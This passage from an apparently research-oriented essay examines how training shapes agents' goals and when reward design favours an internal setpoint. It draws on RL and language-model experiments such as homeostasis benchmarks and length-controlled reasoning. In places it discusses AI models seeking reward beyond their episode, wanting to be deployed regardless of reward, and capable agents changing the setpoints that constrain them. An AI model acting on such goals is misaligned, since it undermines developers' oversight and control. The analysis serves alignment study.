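The size of this penalty depends on what the agent can do in training. Suppose the coin collector can plant a tree that produces coins only after the bell, and planting it means missing one of the ten coins in the room. An agent that wants coins forever would plant the tree and get a return of 9 instead of 10, so training would penalize its goal. If there is no tree and no other way to affect later coins, the same agent gets 10 and the penalty is zero.

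However, a goal doesn't have a time limit by default. A model given five minutes to solve a problem may still have the goal of solving it when the time is up. "Get coins" also seems simpler than "get coins before the episode ends", so if training favours simple goals, it could favour the one without the limit. Carlsmith suggests that a network with a simpler goal might earn slightly more reward because it has more capacity left for collecting coins.

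But it is hard to know which goals are simple for a neural network. Brown and Young's agents mostly generalized by shape, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. If it is this hard to predict whether colour or shape will matter more, we should give little weight to the argument that a goal is simple because a short English sentence can describe it.

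Training also leaves some slack, so a goal can survive even if pursuing it yields slightly less than the maximum reward. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and can't have selected humans for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the very distant future. He cautions against relying heavily on the comparison, since many people who reflect on their goals still choose short-term ones.

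An agent may also measure time in simulation steps, and learn to finish within 600 steps instead of within ten minutes. If the simulation later runs at a sixth of its original speed, those steps take an hour. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, because an episode limit in calendar time may not match any unit the model uses.

But a goal can stay within an episode without referring to time. A model's goal might be only that each answer it gives is honest, regardless of what the answer leads to. This goal doesn't need a deadline, so the argument that deadlines add complexity doesn't count against it.

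Language models also pick up ideas in pretraining, when they learn to predict large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. People often write about an AI model as one entity that takes part in many conversations, so a model that learns to seek reward might count reward in other conversations as its own. Brown and Young's results make it plausible that an early preference can survive later training, but their agents learned to prefer objects in a maze, not to identify with copies of themselves.

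In 2026 one researcher tentatively gave a 55% chance that near-future models that seek reward would care only about reward in the current episode, and a 45% chance that they would care about reward beyond it. These figures are a personal judgement, and they don't apply to models that want something other than reward, such as coins or correct proofs.

Even among models that care about the results of training, goals can have more than two scopes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that an AI might want training to reinforce each action it takes, or might want its developers to deploy it regardless of how much reward it gets. The goal of having each action reinforced could be narrower than an episode.

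### When no stated goal fits

The candidate goals for the coin collector all explain perfect performance in training, but a trained agent needn't perform perfectly or pursue any goal its designers could name. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the contrary belief that training produces a model that achieves the best possible value of its stated objective in the situations it will meet in use.

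Maier and colleagues identify three sources of error. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training situations are only a sample of those it will meet, and the training algorithm may stop before it finds the best network for that sample. The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, which they argue never happens in practice.

This conclusion is correct but weaker than it sounds. A coin collector that misses one coin in a million violates the assumption, yet for most purposes it still collects coins. The second source of error matters most here, because a limited sample of situations can leave many goals equally consistent with training, even if the other two errors are small.

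Many of Metoyer's agents fell much further short of the best return, both those that failed with a reset action and those that farmed relief. After the experiments, Metoyer tested nine of the farming agents on 200 layouts, with needs that grew by 1/20 per step. Their mean discounted return was −0.94, whereas a successful route could earn at least 0.97 on every layout. In earlier recordings of such agents, about half or more of all actions were attempts to pick up or drop objects.

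A goal of repeating pick-ups would describe these agents better than the return they were trained on, although a fixed habit would also fit the recordings. By contrast, Brown and Young's agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training didn't cover. Brown and Young scored each object from some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

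Shah and colleagues attributed a goal to a model if, in a situation unlike its training, it did nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task. This test doesn't require finding the goal inside the network. For example, a coin collector has a setpoint of ten if, in rooms unlike those it trained in, it reliably replaces a missing tenth coin and gives up an eleventh.

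## Design choices that favour an internal setpoint

A test in unfamiliar rooms can show whether a trained agent has a setpoint. Before training, a designer can only estimate whether one is likely, and can compare training set-ups by asking whether an agent would lose reward if it did not compare a present value with a reference. If it would, training works against agents that don't make this comparison. Otherwise, a setpoint might still appear, but the reward does not favour it.

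"Compare" has a modest meaning here. An agent compares if it corrects the value from both sides, however its network works this out.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that training will produce a setpoint has four premises.

1. The reward falls when the quantity departs from the reference in either direction.
2. The agent experiences both kinds of departure in training.
3. No fixed routine that ignores the present value earns as much.
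4. The training algorithm finds a policy that makes the comparison.

If all four conditions are true, the trained agent corrects both shortfalls and surpluses, at least in conditions like those of its training. Each can fail separately. For example, the agent whose score is min(coins, 10) loses nothing by holding an eleventh coin, so its reward gives it no reason to correct a surplus.

Suppose an agent trains with the plain distance penalty around 20°C, but only in winter and with a heater too weak to warm the room above 20°C. Its best policy is to heat at every step. In spring it might keep heating at 26°C, because it was never penalised for that in training. A stronger heater would help, because the agent would overheat the room by mistake early in training and be penalised for it.

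An agent can also earn the highest possible reward with a fixed routine. If the room starts at 20°C and loses exactly 2 degrees per step, the agent can add 2 degrees per step without looking at the temperature.

The premise about learning is the hardest to guarantee. Most of Metoyer's agents with a reset action failed their task even though solving it would have earned more reward, so training won't necessarily find the better policy.

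### Rewards with one side or two

The DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, builds many of its rewards from a function called tolerance. ManiSkill, a robot simulation library, adapted the function. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, tolerance returns 1 when a quantity lies between a lower and an upper bound, and a number between 0 and 1 otherwise. The designer can set the bounds equal to create an exact target, or set one to infinity to leave only a minimum or a maximum.

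The two uses look almost identical in code. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, a humanoid robot that should stand still gets full reward for a horizontal velocity of zero. The reward for either direction of motion is about 0.56 at 1 unit of velocity and 0.1 at 2 units. A robot that should run gets 0.5 at a speed of 5 and 1 at speeds of 10 and 15.

*Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) give the bounds for several other simulated robots.

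| Quantity | Full reward | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity of a humanoid standing still | Exactly 0 | Less reward | Less reward |
| Body angle of a two-legged runner | −0.35 to 0.35 | No reward | No reward |
| Height of a walker that should lie down | 0 to 0.2 | Impossible, because of the floor | Less reward |
| Speed of a walker that should walk | 1 or more | Less reward | No such speed |
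| Speed of a humanoid that should run | 10 or more | Less reward | No such speed |

By this criterion, only the rewards for the standing humanoid's velocity and the runner's angle correct the agent in both directions. The walker that should lie down has an upper and a lower bound on its height, but it can only be too high. A minimum speed gives the agent a goal it can fully satisfy at each step, but a robot that can't reach the minimum will run as fast as possible.

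A paper's wording can hide this difference. *Nested Mixture of Experts* describes the reward for its running robots as a reward for staying close to a desired speed, but the formula sets no upper limit on speed, so a robot running at twice the desired speed would get the full speed reward. The total reward multiplies the speed term by the angle term, combining a minimum for speed with a target band for posture. An agent trained on it therefore has a reason to regulate its posture but not its speed.

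A one-sided reward can still lead to a steady speed. If running faster makes a fall more likely, the best policy may settle slightly above the minimum speed. But the best speed depends on the ground and the robot's legs, so it could change on a softer floor, where a robot with a real speed setpoint would try to keep its old speed.

### Disturbances and staying after arrival

Suppose each episode starts at 15°C and ends as soon as the room reaches 20°C. The agent can heat at every step without checking the temperature, because the environment ends the episode at the right moment. If the episode continues past 20°C, the same policy overheats the room. The agent now has to hold the temperature at 20°C as well as reach it, and holding it calls for comparing the current temperature with the target.

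A fixed schedule can't hold a room at 20°C if the temperature changes at random. Suppose the room starts at 20°C and randomly gains or loses one degree at each step, and the penalty is the squared deviation from 20°C. An agent that reads the thermometer can undo each change one step later, so its expected penalty is 1 per step. If the agent follows a fixed schedule instead, the changes accumulate, and the expected squared deviation after t steps is t.

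In an episode of T steps, the expected total penalty is T for the agent that reads the thermometer and T(T + 1)/2 for the routine. These totals are 10 and 55 for 10 steps, and 100 and 5,050 for 100 steps. Without a time limit, the expected discounted totals are 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ)², so ignoring the thermometer multiplies the penalty by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99.

Discounting and time limits do affect the pressure toward a setpoint, then, although neither creates one. A short horizon makes drift cheap. (These totals are from the start of an episode. Many algorithms also train on later states at full weight, which restores part of the pressure.)

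### What the internal model principle proves

The internal model principle, a control theory theorem that Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s, seems to support a stronger conclusion. People often summarize it as the claim that every good regulator contains a model of what it regulates against.

The theorem itself covers only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and signals that follow a known linear rule, such as staying constant or oscillating at a fixed frequency. A controller that brings the deviation to zero despite such signals, even when the system's properties change slightly, must use the deviation as feedback. Its feedback loop must also contain a copy of the rule that generates the signals.

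Suppose a room loses a constant d degrees per step, and a heater with a target of 20°C adds 0.5e degrees per step, where e is 20 minus the room's temperature. The temperature settles where 0.5e = d, so at d = 2 the room stays at 16°C. Adding a fixed 2 degrees per step to the heater's output removes this error, but only when d = 2. At d = 3, the room settles at 18°C, which is 2 degrees too cold.

Suppose the controller also has a memory z that grows by 0.1e at each step, and the heater adds 0.5e + z. The memory stops changing only when e = 0, so the room can settle only at 20°C, with z equal to d. This works for any constant heat loss. The memory's ability to hold its value serves as the "model" of the disturbance, because a constant disturbance also holds its value.

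A trained network need not store the number 20 anywhere a researcher could read it. In the example, z comes to equal the heat loss regardless of the target. If somebody moved the target to 22°C, z would eventually return to the same number.

The theorem's conditions also don't match ordinary training. A network with a small lasting error still earns nearly full reward, so training doesn't require zero error. The memory can also be outside the network. If the agent's actions turn a heater's dial up or down, the dial's position stores the running total of those adjustments, and a network without memory can regulate the room by reading the temperature and how fast it is changing. When a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) holds the memory, that memory can be spread over many units.

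The theorem suggests that designers can favour agents that accumulate their past deviations by varying the heat loss between episodes and hiding it from the agent. Under those conditions, an agent with nothing like z will have a lasting error and lose reward.

### The reactive policy and targets that vary

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the agent has an internal setpoint. A table that lists "heat" for every temperature below 20°C and "cool" for every temperature above it behaves like a thermostat, even though nothing in it represents 20°C as a target. It still gives the right response when a window is open, even if no window was open during training, as long as the temperature stays within the table's range.

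Such a table has a setpoint by the definition used so far, because it corrects from both sides. A thermostat with its dial glued at 20°C has one too. But the sceptic is right about the representation, since the table has no separate quantity, like a working dial, that one could change to make the whole policy aim elsewhere.

Training with varied targets favours an adjustable internal setpoint. Suppose the target for each episode is a whole number of degrees from 16 to 24°C, all equally likely, and the agent can observe it. An agent that ignores the target and always holds 20°C is off by 2.2 degrees on average. If the target were always 20°C, ignoring it would cause no error.

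A large enough table could still list an action for every pair of target and temperature. Testing the agent on targets left out of training makes such a table a less plausible explanation. If an agent trained on every target except 21°C can hold 21°C, it has probably learned to use the difference between the target and the temperature. Success at a target outside the training range, such as 27°C, would be stronger evidence, because it couldn't come from averaging neighbouring cases.

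**Requested returns.** Decision Transformer, a 2021 method, uses the return as the target. Its network learns from recorded episodes to predict each action from the recent past and the return that followed. The user then requests a return, and the surrounding code subtracts rewards as the agent collects them. If the user requests 7 coins and the agent has collected 3, the code requests 4.

Training here penalizes wrong predictions instead of giving a reward, but the same criterion applies. A network that ignores the requested return predicts badly wherever high and low returns came from different actions. In the method's original tests, higher requests generally led to higher returns within the range of the recordings. However, the code does the subtraction, not the network. If the agent collects an eighth coin by accident, the request becomes −1, and recordings in which nobody ever lost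 reward contain no examples of that case.

Requesting a return can also make the agent choose actions that achieved that return by luck. In recordings of the box that has a 30% chance of holding four coins, every return of 4 came from opening the box. A request for 4 therefore makes the agent open it, even though doing so yields only 1.2 coins on average.

Jobst Heitzig and others have developed aspiration-based agents, which aim for a stated expected total instead of the highest one. If one plan brings 10 coins and another brings 2, an agent that aspires to 6 can choose each with probability one half. Its average is then 6, though no single run brings 6. An agent with a setpoint of 6 would consider both plans equally bad, because each misses by 4. Designers wrote the rule that aspiration-based agents use to compare plans with the target, so these agents show that a target can govern choices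 but not that training would produce one.

**Requested lengths.** Reasoning models are an example closer to current practice. Suppose the prompt requests a length in tokens, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for each token above or below that length. If the requested length is 300, a correct answer of 170 tokens earns 0.961 and one of 600 earns 0.91. To maximise reward, the model should pad the short answer to 300 tokens unless doing so lowers its chance of being correct by more than 3.9 percentage points.

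L1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained on prompts that stated a length, with a penalty of this form, and its responses followed the stated lengths fairly closely. A second version used the stated length as a one-sided limit, a maximum. The two-sided version meets the criterion well because an agent that ignores the stated length loses reward on most prompts.

A language model can't take back tokens it has written, so it can lengthen a response that is below its target length but can only stop once it has passed the target. A model could also choose a terse or wordy style at the start and never track length at all. To tell whether a model is tracking length, a researcher could insert 100 unexpected tokens in the middle of a response and see whether the model shortens the rest.

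*Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) compares three rewards for a language model that predicts how long a disruption will last. Each reward depends on the error, which is the distance between the prediction and the true duration, and only the grader has access to the true duration. The first reward is minus the error. The second is 1 if the error is below a tolerance and 0 otherwise. The third falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the error approaches the tolerance.

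All three are two-sided, but none of them favours a setpoint in the model, because the reference is the true duration, which only the grader has. The model makes one guess and has no deviation to correct. Training should make its guesses more accurate, as with any prediction.

The first form can also favour unreadable answers, because the grader counts them as an error equal to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 minutes, a model that expects to be 30 minutes off would be penalised less for writing nonsense. The two bounded forms remove this incentive by giving an unreadable answer 0, the lowest score. The researchers adopted them for a different reason, which is that the plain error has no limit and can make training collapse.

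### Needs the agent can observe

An agent with a bodily need has to act differently in the same place at different times. Yoshida and colleagues therefore describe its state as including both internal variables, such as hunger, and the external situation. If the agent can't observe its hunger, it can only guess when to eat.

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) used a small simulation to show that an agent can observe a need without having a reason to meet it. One agent, the possessor, had food that it could eat or pass to a partner. Each agent's energy was high or low, and high energy became low with a probability of 0.1 per step. An episode ended in failure if either agent stayed low for ten steps, and otherwise lasted up to 2,000 steps.

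Yoshida and Man varied whether the possessor could see the partner's energy and whether its own drive included half of the partner's drive. They trained 20 agents in each of the four conditions.

| | Partner's need not in the drive | Partner's need in the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's energy hidden | Rarely passed food | Passed food often, without regard to need |
| Partner's energy visible | Rarely passed food | Passed food mainly when the partner was low |

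Letting the possessor see the need made no difference unless the reward depended on the need. When the reward depended on the need but the possessor couldn't see it, the possessor learned a routine that kept both agents alive for long episodes. Training favours acting on the need's present level only when the need is visible and affects the reward.

A second simulation, in which energy varied continuously and the possessor had to carry food to its partner, gave the same pattern. The possessor that couldn't see its partner's energy fed it regardless of its energy level, and the partner's deviation from its setpoint varied widely. These simulations are the best-controlled evidence for any of these design choices, though the tasks are tiny. In the first simulation, the partner couldn't be too full, so that result concerns a minimum rather than a two-sided setpoint.

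Other simulated agents have learned to approach setpoints for several needs at once. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent that moved continuously through its surroundings came close to its setpoint for one resource after 6,000 training iterations and began to approach the other by 8,000. It also learned to walk straight to each resource. Since both levels rose from well below their setpoints, the result is better evidence that the agent can correct a shortage than that it can correct an excess.

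### Setpoints outside the policy

A training process can keep a quantity near a setpoint without producing a network that does the same. In RLHF, designers often subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Some training code adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target. With a target of 6, for example, it might double β when the divergence exceeds 9 and halve it when the divergence falls below 4.

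The code that adjusts β has a setpoint, since it corrects in both directions. The network doesn't observe the divergence, the target or β, and β no longer exists after training. At any given moment, a smaller divergence means a smaller penalty, so no response loses reward for being too close to the original model.

Multipliers that enforce a constraint work in a similar way. Suppose a robot should use at most 10 units of energy per episode. The training code charges the robot λ for each unit, and after each round it changes λ according to

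λ ← max(0, λ + 0.1 × (energy used − 10))

Suppose the training code adjusts λ, the penalty per unit of energy, to keep a robot's consumption within a budget of 10 units. If the robot uses 12 units, λ rises by 0.2, and if it uses 8, λ falls by 0.2, but never below zero. Consumption may hover around 10 during training, which looks like regulation by the robot. But if a worn motor raises consumption to 14 units after training, nothing brings it back down, because the code that adjusted λ is no longer running. The designer could have the robot do some of the comparison itself by letting it observe how much of its budget remains and penalizing it for going over.

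A controller outside the policy can keep running after training. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on animal motivation, proposes that brains keep one running for life. On this account, the hypothalamus monitors needs such as blood sugar and changes how much the learning system values food, so the learned behaviour itself needn't contain the setpoint.

The essay describes how such a system could work in a machine. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the separate values. Suppose going left is worth 8 in food and 1 in water, and going right is worth 1 in food and 6 in water. With equal weights, left wins by 9 to 7. When the agent has eaten, a controller lowers the weight on food to 0.2, and right wins by 6.2 to 2.6. No retraining is necessary. (Choosing the better action this way improves on the fixed policy but needn't give the best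 policy for the new weights.)

One commenter objected that an ordinary learner could do the same if it observed the state of its stomach. The author replied with an experiment in which animals deprived of salt for the first time immediately sought a salty stimulus they had disliked, although they couldn't have learned from experience how to act in that state. Another commenter explained the result by planning, since an animal might imagine how salt would now feel. As the essay describes it, the experiment is consistent with both explanations. The author also says that the evidence that large artificial networks allow this kind of control is speculative.

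The controller's location matters a good deal for safety. People can inspect and adjust a setpoint in outer code, but it limits the agent only while that code runs, and a capable agent could have goals that give it a reason to change the setpoint.

### Homeostatic benchmarks

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built small grid worlds to test whether agents can keep needs within a range. The agent moves on a floor of 5 by 5 tiles. In the homeostasis task, it observes its own food level and loses points when that level is too low or too high. Other versions add a need for drink, or add gold that the agent can collect without limit.

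Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, with three network designs each. Every design had 100 separate trials of about a million training steps and then 100 test episodes of 400 steps. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, in a single trial, with one practice episode that showed its rewards and then one test episode that did not. For comparison, he included an agent that acted at random and one that followed handwritten rules.

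| Task, with a new layout each episode | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food in a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink in a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink in a range, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

DQN could evidently find food, since it did almost as well as the handwritten rules when more food was always better. When the task was to hold food within a range, no trained agent did noticeably better than chance. Even with a layout that never changed, the best DQN agent scored −72.91, far below the handwritten rules' 8.20.

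The agents failed even though the reward in this task was two-sided and the need was observable, so the premise about learning can be weak. Such agents may still be able to learn homeostasis, given the successes in other simulations. It is unclear from the average scores whether an agent starved or overate. GPT-4o-mini and two of the A2C agents all scored −92.75, in different versions of the task, which suggests that they failed in the same way.

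Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map in *BioBlue* to test language models on regulation alone. At each step the model received its current level, its target, its latest rewards and the full history, and output the number of units to consume. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku for 10 trials of 100 steps on each task.

In the task with a single target, the level also changed at random by −5 to +3 units per step. Consuming one unit at every step would cancel the average change, but the random part would accumulate. After 15 steps its standard deviation would be 10 units, which is the edge of the penalty-free band, so a fixed routine fails. Both models largely succeeded, comparing the level with its target and waiting when it was too high.

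With two independent targets, both models often started well and then failed. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption 5 units at a time, with a few pauses, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. By then the level was 10,984 units above its target. Under the published formula, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for excess, and both numbers were available to the model.

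Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble a runaway optimizer, but they also offer another explanation, that the model is continuing the pattern of its recent answers. Steps of exactly 5 units fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a desire for more. In another task, about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini drifted into a fixed and hardly greedy routine, repeating 2, 3, 4 even while the stock was at its maximum.

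Another task rewarded two separate totals, with diminishing returns on each. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same total for 90 steps. At the last step those units earned about 0.9 points, but they would have earned about 6.3 on the neglected total. A hint in the instructions about keeping the two totals balanced helped but didn't prevent such failures.

Neither model was trained on these tasks, so the results show how well a language model follows a stated setpoint but give little evidence about whether a training reward would instil one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected the printed examples to illustrate failures and gave no overall failure rate. Both models date from 2024, and no published results for newer models on these tasks are known. Current models may do much better, particularly if they can write a short program to make the comparison.

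### How the choices rank

The most direct evidence would come from training otherwise identical agents on one-sided and two-sided rewards and examining their networks. A researcher could look for the deviation from the setpoint with a probe, a simple model trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. Because a network may carry information it doesn't use, the researcher would also have to alter the internal target and check that the agent regulates toward the new value. No known study has done this, so every rating of evidence below rests on behaviour or calculation.

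Reward clipping can weaken a two-sided reward. If the penalty is the distance from 20°C in degrees and the designer clips the reward at −1, the agent receives the same penalty at 23°C as at 21°C.

The table runs from the strongest pressure toward a setpoint to the weakest. The ratings are for agents that can't escape the penalty by ending the episode.

| Design choice | Pressure on the agent to compare | Evidence |
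|---|---|---|
| Two-sided penalty, varied targets as input, continuing disturbances | Strong, since the agent needs both the value and the target | Moderate for following stated lengths; none from inside the network |
| Two-sided penalty, one fixed target, continuing disturbances | Strong for correction from both sides, weak for a separate, adjustable target | Mixed: some simulated agents approach their setpoints, but Pihlakas's trained agents failed |
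| Observable need that affects the reward | Moderate to strong, depending on how well a routine does | Good but small-scale, from Yoshida and Man |
| Requested return as input | Moderate; outside code computes what remains | Moderate within the range of the recordings |
| Two-sided penalty without disturbances | Weak, since a fixed routine may do as well | Calculation only |
| Minimum speed or other one-sided reward | None against a surplus | Strong, from the reward formula |
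| Adaptive penalty or constraint multiplier | None toward the training code's target | Strong, from the update rule |
| Time limit | None by itself; a short one makes drift cheaper | Strong, by calculation |
| Discounting | None by itself; a low γ makes drift cheaper | Strong, by calculation |
| Reward clipping | None by itself; it can hide the size of a deviation | Strong, by calculation |
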